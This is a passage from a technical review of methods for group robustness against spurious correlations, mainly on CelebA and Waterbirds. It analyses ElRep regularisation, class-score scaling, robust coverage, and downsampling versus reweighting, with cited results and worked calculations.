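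Wen and colleagues ran each real-data experiment with three random seeds, but repeated training does not remove the noise from a small test set. When accuracy on the 180 blond men is near 50%, sampling error alone gives it a standard error of 3.7 points. The curve for the 2,480 blond women is much more reliable, with a standard error of less than one point at 80%.

The trends cannot continue indefinitely. Wen and colleagues warn that a very large penalty overwhelms the classification loss, but they do not say at what λ this happens. Beyond that point, the network would predict the same label for every face, which would be right for two groups and wrong for the other two. Under ERM, that label would be "not blond", so accuracy in both blond groups would eventually fall to zero.

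### Weaker reliance on gender or a lower threshold

A penalty could raise accuracy on blond men by weakening the network's reliance on gender, or by lowering the amount of evidence it needs before it answers "blond". A simple model shows how the effects differ. Suppose the network gives each face a score and answers "blond" if the score is above a threshold t. The hair contributes a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 1, centred on c for blond faces and −c for the others. Gender adds g to every woman's score and subtracts g from every man's. The accuracies are then

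blond women: Φ(c + g − t)

blond men: Φ(c − g − t)

non-blond women: Φ(c − g + t)

non-blond men: Φ(c + g + t)

where Φ is again the normal probability function. Seo and Han's three accuracy figures for ERM (worst-group, average and unweighted mean) are enough to fix the three unknowns, if blond men are the worst group. They give c = 1.37, g = 0.60 and t = 1.17. The table compares two changes to this model, setting g to zero and lowering t by 0.60, with the trends in Wen and colleagues' sweep.

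| Group | ERM | No reliance on gender | Lower threshold | Trend in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 79.0% | 58.1% | 92.1% | Rises |
| Blond men | 34.5% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Rises |
| Non-blond women | 97.4% | 99.5% | 91.0% | Falls |
| Non-blond men | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% | Falls |

Relying less on gender and lowering the threshold have the same effect on men, because gender lowers every man's score by the same amount. Only the women's accuracies can therefore distinguish the two explanations. If the penalty mainly weakened reliance on gender, accuracy would fall on blond women and rise on non-blond women. In the sweep, accuracy rises on blond women and falls on non-blond women, which fits a lower threshold.

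This is an inference from the direction of the curves, and Wen and colleagues do not draw it. Reliance on gender could also weaken while the threshold falls by enough to outweigh the effect on women. A narrower gap between blond women and blond men would not show that reliance on gender had weakened, because lowering the threshold alone narrows that gap from 44.5 to 34.0 points in the table.

The accuracies behind the curves would allow a better test. Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies for blond women and blond men and subtracting gives 2g, whatever the threshold. In the table, this difference is 1.21 both for ERM and after the threshold falls. A decrease in this difference as λ grew would be evidence of weaker reliance on gender, to the extent that the simple model holds.

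The curve was different in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025), which directly weakens a spurious feature in a trained network by editing one weight at an adjustable rate. Beyond a certain rate, worst-group accuracy declined because a different group, which still relied on the removed feature, became the worst. The simple model predicts the same for blond women if the network stops using gender.

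A low-rank penalty also might not weaken reliance on gender. *Self supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (2024) uses such a penalty to train a deliberately biased model, on the grounds that it limits the variety of features the model learns. The biased model then helps to find training examples on which the spurious feature is misleading.

### Why the threshold might fall

Under ERM, one would expect a penalty on the features to move the classifier towards the common class, "not blond". As the features shrink, they have less effect on the last layer's output for each face, and the layer's constant term, which neither norm penalises, favours that class.

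*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports this kind of effect for weight decay. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, so each token is in effect a class. As weight decay increased, the loss on rare tokens rose considerably, while the loss on frequent tokens hardly changed. The average training loss reflected little of this rise because rare tokens contribute little to it.

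The trends in the ElRep sweep are easier to explain if Wen and colleagues trained with a method that gives small groups extra weight, such as upweighting or group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues' weight-decay results suggest that this extra weight matters more once a strong penalty keeps the model from fitting the training data perfectly.

### Scaling class scores after training

Seo and Han showed how much a change of threshold can achieve by itself. A trained classifier gives each class a score and normally chooses the class with the highest one. Class-specific scaling first multiplies each class's score by a fixed factor. If p is the score for "blond", 1 − p is the score for "not blond" and s is the factor for "blond", the classifier answers "blond" when

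s × p > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + s)

With s = 1 the threshold is the usual 0.5, and with s = 4 it falls to 0.2. Seo and Han tried 401 factors, from about 1/17,000 to 17,000. They chose the one that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, then applied it to the test data.

For an ERM network on CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8% without changing the network's features or weights. Average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.2%, according to a supplementary table that gives the scaled worst-group accuracy as 82.1% rather than 82.8%. The simple model of scores predicts a worst-group accuracy of 78% at the best threshold, not far from the real result, and an average accuracy of only 88%.

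The method needs few validation images. With 1% of the validation set, worst-group accuracy was still 79.2%, although the standard deviation over three runs rose to 10.3 points. *HSFM* (2026) reports 182 blond men in the full validation set, so a 1% sample would typically contain about two.

### Why scaling helps less on Waterbirds

On CelebA, blond men (the smallest group) and blond women (the second smallest) belong to the same class, so lowering the threshold for that class improves accuracy on both. On Waterbirds, the two small groups belong to different classes, so lowering the threshold for "waterbird" improves accuracy on waterbirds on land but causes more errors on landbirds on water.

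Seo and Han's results reflect this difference. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-18 on CelebA and ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Class reweighting multiplies each example's training loss by a factor that is larger for rarer classes.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 76.3% |
| Class reweighting during training | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| ERM with one scaling factor per class | 82.8% | 81.6% |
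| ERM with separate factors for each gender or background | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 88.0% |

Class reweighting more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA but made no difference on Waterbirds. Ordinary class-specific scaling raised it by 48 points on CelebA and 5 on Waterbirds, where average accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

Using separate factors for men and women, or for land and water backgrounds, lets the threshold depend on the spurious feature. In the simple model, this can cancel g completely. Seo and Han trained a second model to recognise the spurious feature and used it to choose the right factors for each test image. Gender labels for 0.1% of the CelebA training images, about 160 faces, were enough to reach a worst-group accuracy of 88.4%.

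On CelebA, one factor per class achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from separate factors, compared with two-fifths on Waterbirds. ERM's low worst-group accuracy on CelebA seems to come mostly from a threshold that is too high for blond faces, while more of the problem on Waterbirds comes from the background.

Seo and Han also developed a version that does not need to identify the spurious feature in test images. It sorts images into 20 clusters by their features and chooses separate factors for each cluster. Worst-group accuracy reached 87.2% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds. However, choosing 20 sets of factors takes more validation data. With 1% of the CelebA validation set, worst-group accuracy was only 60.4%, well below the result with one factor per class.

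*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) provides similar evidence from retraining the last layer of an ERM network. On CelebA, retraining on a class-balanced set raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 67.7%, while a group-balanced set raised it to 88.3%. On Waterbirds, the class-balanced set raised it only from 74.9% to 75.5%, while the group-balanced set raised it to 91.5%. The class-balanced set included difficult examples found by clustering, so the gain on CelebA may not come entirely from class balance.

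Correcting for group size as well as class size can change individual predictions. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) trains a model to score the groups, subtracts the logarithm of each group's share of the data from that group's score, and combines the scores of groups with the same label. The subtraction is equivalent to dividing each group's probability by its share.

Suppose a face has a 5% probability of being a blond man, 1% a blond woman, 93% a non-blond man and 1% a non-blond woman. Dividing each probability by that group's share of the CelebA training data and adding the results within each class gives 5.9 for "blond" and 2.3 for "not blond", so the answer is "blond". Dividing each class's total probability by the class's share instead gives 0.40 and 1.10, so the answer is "not blond". The answers differ because blond men are rare even among blond faces, and only the group shares account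 for this.

### The trade-off curve and robust coverage

Each scaling factor gives an average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy. Plotting these pairs for all factors gives a trade-off curve for a single trained network. Changing the factor moves the network along its curve, and only changing the network itself can produce a different curve.

The ordinary factor of 1 may not be a good choice for either measure. When Seo and Han chose the factor with the highest average accuracy for ERM on CelebA, average accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8% and worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 45.0%. An apparent improvement in both measures can therefore come from changing the threshold alone.

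Seo and Han introduced robust coverage to summarise a curve in one number. For each threshold a between 0 and 100%, they find the highest worst-group accuracy among the factors that keep average accuracy at or above a. If no factor does so, the value is zero. Robust coverage is the mean of these values over 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds, which approximates the area under the best part of the curve. The figures below are for CelebA.

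| Method | Worst group before scaling | Average before scaling | Worst group after scaling | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 95.5% | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| Class reweighting | 70.6% | 94.2% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| JTT | 75.1% | 89.8% | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 87.3% |

Class reweighting looks far better than ERM before scaling, but the two methods have almost the same coverage. Seo and Han conclude that class reweighting reaches a point on ERM's curve that changing the threshold could have reached without new training. JTT also looks better than ERM before scaling, but its coverage is almost 6 points lower than ERM's. Group DRO has the highest coverage of the four. On Waterbirds, coverage was 76.1% for ERM, 73.6% for class reweighting and 83.4% for group DRO.

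Coverage is a limited measure because it gives equal weight to every average accuracy from 0 to 100%, including values too low for anyone to want. Suppose a curve has a worst-group accuracy of 80% at any average accuracy up to 92%, and 45% at averages from 92% to 96%. Its coverage is 75.4%, but the range from 92% to 96%, where the trade-off occurs, contributes only 1.8 points. Coverage therefore mostly reflects the highest worst-group accuracy on the curve.

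A single number also cannot show that two curves cross. On CelebA, group DRO's curve reaches higher worst-group accuracies than ERM's, but when Seo and Han scaled group DRO to raise its average accuracy, it reached at most 93.9%, compared with 95.8% for ERM. Someone who needs an average accuracy of 95% would have to use ERM, despite its lower coverage.

The published coverage values also need some care. ERM's average accuracy peaks at 95.8%, so a coverage of 83.0% requires a worst-group accuracy of at least 86.6% somewhere on the curve. The factor chosen on validation data gives only 82.8%, so the coverage must either include better factors or come from different data. A supplementary table gives coverage of 78.9% for ERM and 84.2% for group DRO, so it is safer to compare values only within the same table.

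### Whether ElRep improves the curve

One could test what ElRep's penalty changes by training a network at each λ, scaling its class scores over a wide range of factors, and comparing the resulting curves of worst-group accuracy against average accuracy. If the curves coincided, the penalty would only have changed the threshold. If a larger λ gave higher worst-group accuracy at the same average accuracy, the network would have improved in a way that changing the threshold could not reproduce.

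Wen and colleagues did not do this. In their main results on CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy was almost 8 points higher with ElRep than with last-layer weight decay, and its average accuracy was 0.3 points lower. In Seo and Han's ERM experiment, scaling alone changed worst-group accuracy by about 10 points and average accuracy by 0.3 points. The weight-decay network might therefore have matched ElRep with a different threshold.

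ElRep's results are mixed when it is combined with other training methods. Wen and colleagues tested each norm alone, and then both together, with training on a subsample and with PDE. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA, followed by average accuracy.

| Training method | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Both norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 87.8% / 91.9% | 88.9% / 91.3% | 89.6% / 91.1% |
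| PDE | 90.2% / 91.7% | 91.4% / 91.9% | 91.4% / 92.4% |

With subsampling, worst-group accuracy rose as average accuracy fell, which could be movement along a single trade-off curve. PDE had higher worst-group and average accuracy with the two norms than with the Frobenius norm alone. This may indicate a better trade-off curve, but a threshold that was initially too low or too high could also explain it.

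Even a better trade-off curve would not prove that the network relies less on gender, because the network might instead recognise hair better. Deng and colleagues describe a test that could check this more directly. It removes the component of each image's features along the line connecting the mean features of men and women, then measures how the network's accuracy changes in each group. If a penalty weakens reliance on gender, these changes should shrink as λ grows.

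Deng and colleagues point out that the test is imperfect. Women in CelebA are blond more often than men, so the line between their mean features also contains information about hair colour. Removing it could lower accuracy even in a network that ignores gender. Using the difference between men and women with the same hair colour would avoid much of this problem.

Another approach is to repeat the sweep on data in which neither class is rare. *HSFM* uses a version of CelebA whose training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. Both classes have 5,100 examples, but gender strongly predicts hair colour. Weaker reliance on gender should raise accuracy in both small groups, whereas a shift towards predicting either hair colour would raise it in one and lower it in the other. The *HSFM* test set has only 100 images per group, so the full CelebA test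 set would give more precise results.

A sweep on the standard Waterbirds data would also help, since its small groups belong to different classes. If accuracy rose on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, a change of threshold could not fully explain the gains.

### Other evidence that regularisation affects classes unequally

Regularisation, which includes penalties and other ways to limit overfitting, can change accuracy by different amounts in different classes even without a known spurious feature. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun studied this in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of random cropping, which shows the network only part of each training image, and separately with different amounts of weight decay. They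 averaged each setting's results over 20 networks.

As the smallest permitted crop shrank from the whole image to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%. Introducing random crops also lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. Balestriero and colleagues explain that a crop can remove what identifies the object, and that the crop size at which this happens depends on the class. A network that learns to give the original label to a crop that no longer shows the object will mislabel similar images.

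That explanation does not apply to weight decay, which does not change the images, yet increasing weight decay also raised accuracy in some classes and lowered it in others. Balestriero and colleagues used a statistical test at 95% confidence to look for classes whose accuracy did not improve when they added regularisation. For ResNet-50, these were 4.5% of classes with random crops and 30.3% with weight decay. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, another image network, they were 0.1% and 78.8%. The test can miss some of the inequality because it does not detect classes that improve much less than others.

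The effect of cropping also carried over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to recognise 10,000 classes of plants, animals and other organisms. Random cropping during the original training lowered accuracy in one of the new classes from 70% to 30%. The original last layer was no longer in use, so this drop must come from the frozen features, and scaling the old network's class scores could not have revealed it.

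*Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the augmentation with the best average accuracy on ImageNet can lower accuracy in individual classes by as much as 20%. These results make a class-wide change in the ElRep sweep less surprising, though they do not predict which class would gain.

More recent evidence suggests that weight decay often matters less than other training choices. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned ERM on seven image datasets. The optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and its learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and the gaps between groups, while weight decay had less effect. Most methods designed to reduce those gaps did not do significantly better than the tuned ERM.

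Tan and colleagues sort methods by whether they raise accuracy in both demographic groups, raise it in one at the expense of the other, or lower it in both. On CelebA, they compare accuracy for men and women on recognising wavy hair, without separating people who have wavy hair from those who don't. On the blond-hair task, comparing only men with women would hide most of the changes in the ElRep sweep. Only about 2% of the men in the test set are blond, so a 40-point gain for blond men would raise accuracy on men as a whole by less than one point.

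## Downsampling the majority groups

Downsampling changes the training data instead of the loss. It usually keeps every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. Papers also call this subsampling, undersampling or subsetting. On CelebA it leaves 1,387 faces in each group, or 5,548 of the original 162,770. On Waterbirds it leaves 56 images in each group, or 224 of 4,795. In the remaining data, the two classes are equally common and the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

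Reweighting aims for the same balance without discarding examples, by weighting each example's loss in inverse proportion to its group's size. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues prove in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) that the two methods have the same solution when data are unlimited, because the weights cancel the group sizes. With limited data and a large network, they can produce very different classifiers.

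### Memorising the exceptions

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* compares the two methods in models of different sizes. On CelebA, the researchers trained ResNet-10, a small image network, with reweighting and varied its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group test error was 25.6%. Wider networks fitted every training example, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among models too small to fit the training data and 42.4% among models that fitted it perfectly.

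Like group DRO, reweighting has little effect once a model fits every training example. With or without the weights, linear classifiers trained with the usual logistic loss then converge to the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes.

The researchers hypothesise that, among the many models that fit the training data perfectly, training favours the one that has to memorise the fewest examples. They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each example has 100 core features, which equal the label (+1 or −1) plus noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious features, which equal the spurious attribute plus noise of variance 1.

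These figures determine how many examples a model must memorise. The average of the core features has noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is wrong for 16% of examples. The average of the spurious features almost always reveals the attribute, and the attribute is misleading only in the minority groups.

| Feature the model relies on | Examples to memorise, all 3,000 | Examples to memorise, 150 per group |
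|---|---|---|
| Core | about 476 | about 95 |
| Spurious | 300 | 300 |

On the full dataset, relying on the spurious features takes less memorising than relying on the core features, and reweighting does not change that. Downsampling removes most of the examples that a model relying on the core features would have to memorise, but leaves the number of exceptions to the spurious features unchanged.

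The experiments fit this account. With reweighting, the lowest worst-group error on the artificial data was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. Large models levelled off at around 55%. When noise replaced the spurious features, or the groups were equal in size, large models had the lowest worst-group error.

The researchers also prove a version of the argument for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that it can use to memorise examples. The squared weights needed to fit the data grow with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. Under the theorem's conditions, a large enough model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group, while a small reweighted model can misclassify less than a quarter. However, the theorem requires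 the minority groups to make up no more than 1 in 2,001 examples, about a hundredth of their share in Waterbirds.

With downsampled data, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors on all three datasets. On CelebA, a large network trained on the downsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best reweighted network, which was trained on all the data. Unlike strong weight decay, downsampling lets a model fit its training data perfectly, but it makes that fit less likely to depend on the spurious feature.

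### Group proportions without memorisation

Group proportions also matter for reasons other than memorisation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch. Each batch contains new examples, so the network has nothing to memorise.

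The label in their model depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither input alone predicts the label. A third input matches the label in all examples except a share q, and these exceptions form the minority group. The network learns this simple spurious input first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority examples confidently, they have little further effect on the weights, and the network almost stops learning the XOR rule.

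LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if q is small enough relative to the number of inputs, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This happens even when there is enough data that the model would learn the XOR rule if the spurious input were absent.

A larger minority share changes the outcome, because the minority examples then push the weight on the spurious input back down. In simulations with larger shares, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although some of its units still responded to the spurious input. In a simplified model of a single unit, the strength of the XOR signal grows at the rate

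2q(1 − q) × log((1 − q)/q)

This is 0.09 for a minority share of 1% and 0.40 for a share of 10%. If the signal starts at a strength of 0.01, it overtakes the spurious feature after about 59 units of training time at the 1% share and 13 at the 10% share.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's results suggest one reason downsampling could help, although they did not test it. Reweighting should help in their setting for the same reason, since a model trained on fresh data cannot memorise the minority examples.

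### The most extreme examples

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) give another explanation. A maximum-margin classifier depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, and a larger group contains more extreme examples, so it pushes the boundary further from its own centre.

Suppose two classes are normally distributed along one feature, with means of −4 and +4 and a standard deviation of 1. The first class has 10,000 training examples and the second has 100. On average, the example closest to the other class is 3.85 from its own mean in the large class but only 2.51 in the small one. The boundary is halfway between these two examples, so it is about 0.67 too close to the small class.

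| | Errors per million, large class | Errors per million, small class |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with all the data | 1.5 | 437 |
| Boundary with 100 examples per class | 32 | 32 |

Discarding 9,900 examples cuts the error in the small class by a factor of nearly 14 and raises it in the large class by a factor of about 20. The small class's gain depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class is spread evenly over a fixed range, both samples reach almost to the edge of that range, so the boundary stays near the middle and discarding data does not help.

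When the classes are balanced but the groups are not, the boundary tilts towards the spurious feature instead of shifting. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that downsampling then helps if the large groups extend further than the small ones by more than twice the distance the spurious feature moves each group's centre. For normally distributed groups of 10,000 and 100, the feature must move each centre by less than about 0.67 standard deviations, so the proof covers only a fairly weak spurious feature at these sizes.

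They also refitted the last layer of ERM-trained ResNet-50 networks on group-balanced data, first with all the features and then with only the four combinations of features that explained about 99% of the variation.

| Dataset | Features | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, balanced | Average, ERM | Average, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All 2,048 | 63% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| Waterbirds | Four combinations | 66% | 89% | 88% | 94% |
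| CelebA | All 2,048 | 36% | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| CelebA | Four combinations | 40% | 83% | 95% | 90% |

Balancing the data helped about as much when the last layer had only four inputs, which gave it little capacity to memorise thousands of images. Memorisation in the last layer is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although the network that produced the features may have memorised examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues also found that the main features had tails, which evenly spread data would not have. This is consistent with their theory but is a weak test of it, because few real measurements are evenly spread.

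On CelebA, balancing the groups lowered average accuracy from 95% to 91%. If blond men were the worst group, accuracy on everyone else fell by about 4.5 points. The Waterbirds average rose, probably because it is a raw average over the test set.

### What the discarded data are worth

Discarding 97% of CelebA seems wasteful, but the discarded examples may contain little information about the smallest group. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a limit for data with one common class and one rare class. They measure error on a test set with equal numbers of each. For any training method, there is some data distribution on which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

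1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of training examples in the rare class. The number of examples in the common class does not appear. Even with unlimited data on the common class, a learner cannot know whether a given input is more likely to come from the rare one. A simple method trained on downsampled data matches this rate, so no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Halving the limit takes eight times as many rare examples.

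The proof covers a single feature whose distribution changes smoothly. Chatterji and colleagues prove a similar result for groups, but only when the groups' features overlap little. If they overlap a lot, examples from the large group also help with the small one. In an experiment with two CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy rose greatly with more examples of the rare class but changed little with more of the common class.

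Chatterji and colleagues also summarise a 2022 study in which Idrissi and colleagues compared downsampling with reweighting, group DRO and JTT. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Downsampling | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.1% ± 1.1 | 87.6% ± 1.6 |
| CelebA | 85.6% ± 2.3 | 86.9% ± 1.1 |
| CivilComments | 71.8% ± 1.4 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.9% ± 0.8 | 78.0% ± 0.7 |

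Downsampling did about as well as the best alternative on three of the four datasets. On MultiNLI it was nine points worse, so the discarded sentence pairs must have been useful there. Pairs with and without words such as "never" presumably have much in common, and a worst-case theorem does not rule out learning from what they share.

Other theoretical work favours keeping the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses last-layer retraining with one rare class and finds that downsampling gives higher error in both classes than a suitably weighted loss. Downsampling leaves fewer examples for the same number of features, which makes overfitting worse. At CelebA's class proportions, it raises the ratio of features to examples by a factor of 3.4. Downsampling and weighting perform equally well when examples greatly outnumber features. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) derives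 a larger main error term for downsampling than for oversampling, which adds copies or synthetic versions of the rare examples. But the oversampling bounds include a further term, absent from the downsampling bound, for how well the added examples represent the rare class.

### When balancing fails

Balancing the classes is easier than balancing the groups because it does not require labels for the spurious feature. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that discarding data from the larger class helped on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

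The difference comes from the group sizes. CelebA has tens of thousands of non-blond men and non-blond women, so both groups remain large after the cut. The share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, each class contains a small group, and cutting landbirds to the number of waterbirds reduces landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. The background still matches the bird in 95% of the remaining images, so the spurious feature is as predictive as before and the model has fewer exceptions to learn from.

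LaBonte and colleagues also tried two methods that keep all the data, upweighting the rare class and upsampling it (drawing its examples more often). On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under both methods collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the smallest group in the rare class, such as blond men, because the network trains on the same few images repeatedly.

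Idrissi and colleagues got good results with class-balanced upsampling, but they tuned it extensively using group labels. LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings, trained about three times as long as usual on CelebA and did not stop early. Well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports a similar decline on the same two datasets when upsampling or upweighting balances the groups instead of the classes.

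A compromise is to discard part of the larger class and upsample the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. LaBonte and colleagues found that this beat each of the three methods used alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat downsampling.

Balancing the groups also depends on accurate group labels. Stromberg and colleagues show that downsampling and reweighting lose their benefit as errors in the labels for the spurious feature increase. Suppose two minority groups each make up 2.5% of the data and 5% of these labels are wrong. Half the examples labelled as minority then belong to the majority groups. By Stromberg and colleagues' formula, each minority group makes up only 12.6% of the "balanced" data instead of 25%. With 10% of labels wrong, the share falls to 8.2%. If half the labels are wrong, downsampling has no effect on the proportions.

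### Reversing the classes in the ElRep sweep

Wen and colleagues used downsampling to check the trends in their CelebA sweep, in which a stronger ElRep penalty raised accuracy on blond faces and lowered it on non-blond faces. They randomly cut both non-blond groups to "approximately 1%" and varied the penalty strengths again. The trends reversed, with stronger penalties now raising accuracy on non-blond faces and lowering it on blond faces.

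"Approximately 1%" could mean 1% of each group or 1% of the whole dataset. This table shows the training data under both readings.

| Group | Before the cut | 1% of each group | 1% of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 (44.0%) | 716 (2.8%) | 1,628 (5.9%) |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 (41.1%) | 669 (2.6%) | 1,628 (5.9%) |
| Blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) | 22,880 (89.2%) | 22,880 (83.1%) |
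| Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 1,387 (5.4%) | 1,387 (5.0%) |
| All blond faces | 14.9% | 94.6% | 88.2% |

Under either reading, "blond" goes from the rare class to the common one. Cutting the groups to equal size would instead leave neither class rare.

The second sweep changes which class is rare but hardly changes the relation between gender and hair colour. In the original data, the odds of being blond are 15.4 times as high for women as for men. Removing the same fraction of both non-blond groups leaves this ratio unchanged, and cutting each to 1,628 raises it only to 16.5.

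This helps to separate the two explanations for the original trends, weaker reliance on gender and a shift in the threshold for answering "blond". Weaker reliance on gender should move each group's accuracy in the same direction in both sweeps. It should lower accuracy on non-blond men, because relying on gender helps to classify them correctly, but their accuracy rose in the second sweep. A shift towards predicting the rare class fits both sweeps, since that class was "blond" in the first and "not blond" in the second.

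It is less clear whether the penalty favours rare classes or small groups. Blond men are the best test, because after downsampling they are a small group within the common class. Their accuracy should still rise if the penalty favours small groups, but should fall, as it does for blond women, if the penalty favours the rare class. Wen and colleagues say that the majority and minority groups switched roles, which implies a fall for both blond groups, but they do not discuss blond men separately or list the accuracies.

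The size of the cut also matters for this test. Keeping 1% of each majority group would leave about twice as many blond men as non-blond men, so blond men would no longer be the smallest group. Keeping 1% of the dataset would leave blond men the smallest group, but only just.

The simple model of scores from the first sweep gives a rough idea of where the new curves might start under ERM. Keeping 1% of each non-blond group multiplies the odds of "blond" by 100. If the classifier adjusts fully, the threshold t falls by log(100)/(2c), or 1.68, from 1.17 to −0.51. Accuracy would then be about 99% on blond women, 90% on blond men, 93% on non-blond men and 60% on non-blond women. The worst group would change from blond men to non-blond women, because non-blond is now the rare class and gender makes the women in it harder to classify than the men.

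Average accuracy may also behave differently. Wen and colleagues do not say whether they downsampled the test set too. If they did not, the average would still depend mostly on accuracy for non-blond faces, which now rises with λ.

### Penalties on groups of equal size

When all groups are the same size, a general penalty does not systematically favour the spurious feature. In the two-feature ridge example, equal group sizes make the correlation α zero. The spurious weight is then zero at every penalty strength. The penalty shrinks the output to 1/(1 + τ) in all four groups, so there is no trade-off between majority and minority groups.

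A penalty can still reduce overfitting, which is a greater risk after downsampling removes most of the data. A feature unrelated to the label typically has a chance correlation of about 0.07 with it in 224 images, compared with 0.014 in 4,795. Downsampling balances only the spurious feature that defines the groups, and a network can combine many other weak, accidental correlations. Penalising large weights or features limits how much the network can gain from them.

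Stromberg and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a strong ℓ1 penalty on the last layer helps to select core features when the groups are balanced. They argue that on unbalanced data the same penalty selects spurious features instead, and they use this to find minority examples without group labels. They first train a heavily penalised last layer on the unbalanced data and treat the examples it misclassifies as the minority. They then train a new last layer on all the data, with extra weight on those examples and another ℓ1 penalty.

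ElRep's results on group-balanced subsamples also suggest a benefit, but the size of it is uncertain.

| Dataset | Worst group, subsample | Worst group, with ElRep | Average, subsample | Average, with ElRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.9% ± 2.3 | 88.7% ± 0.3 | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 86.1% ± 1.9 | 89.6% ± 0.3 | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| CivilComments | 64.7% ± 7.8 | 70.8% ± 0.5 | 83.7% | 82.1% |

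Wen and colleagues again copied the figures without ElRep from earlier papers. With plain downsampling, Idrissi and colleagues got 89.1% on Waterbirds and 71.8% on CivilComments, higher than both the copied figures and the results with ElRep. ElRep beats both the copied figure and Idrissi and colleagues' result only on CelebA. Its gain of 3.5 points there means about six more people classified correctly, if the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set.

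Combining the two norms also made little difference on two of the datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with the Frobenius norm alone and 88.7% with either the nuclear norm alone or both norms. On CivilComments, all three results were between 70.3% and 70.8%. Again, every run included a penalty, so these comparisons cannot show how much either norm contributes.

The standard deviations between runs were much lower with ElRep on all three datasets, which may be a more useful effect. Downsampling keeps a small random sample of the majority examples, and a penalised network might depend less on which ones are kept. However, each standard deviation comes from only three runs.

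## Choosing the penalty when only minority accuracy matters

Wen and colleagues conclude from their CelebA sweeps that someone who cares only about accuracy on small groups can make both of ElRep's penalty strengths "arbitrarily large", "as long as the regularization term does not overwhelm the classification loss". Their plots partly support this. Accuracy on blond faces rose with the penalty, and after they downsampled the non-blond faces, accuracy rose on those instead. But the advice depends almost entirely on the condition about the classification loss, and they give no rule for recognising when a penalty is too strong.

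Maximising minority accuracy alone does not require a network. Both of the groups that Wen and colleagues call minorities have blond hair, so a program that answers "blond" for every face is 100% accurate on them. Anyone who would reject that program also cares about accuracy on the other faces, and has to decide how much weight to give it.

### When a penalty is too strong

In a linear model, the limit has a formula. In Wen and colleagues' Proposition 5.2, with two features of correlation ρ and unpenalised weights u < v, both weights become zero once

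λ₁ ≥ v + ρu

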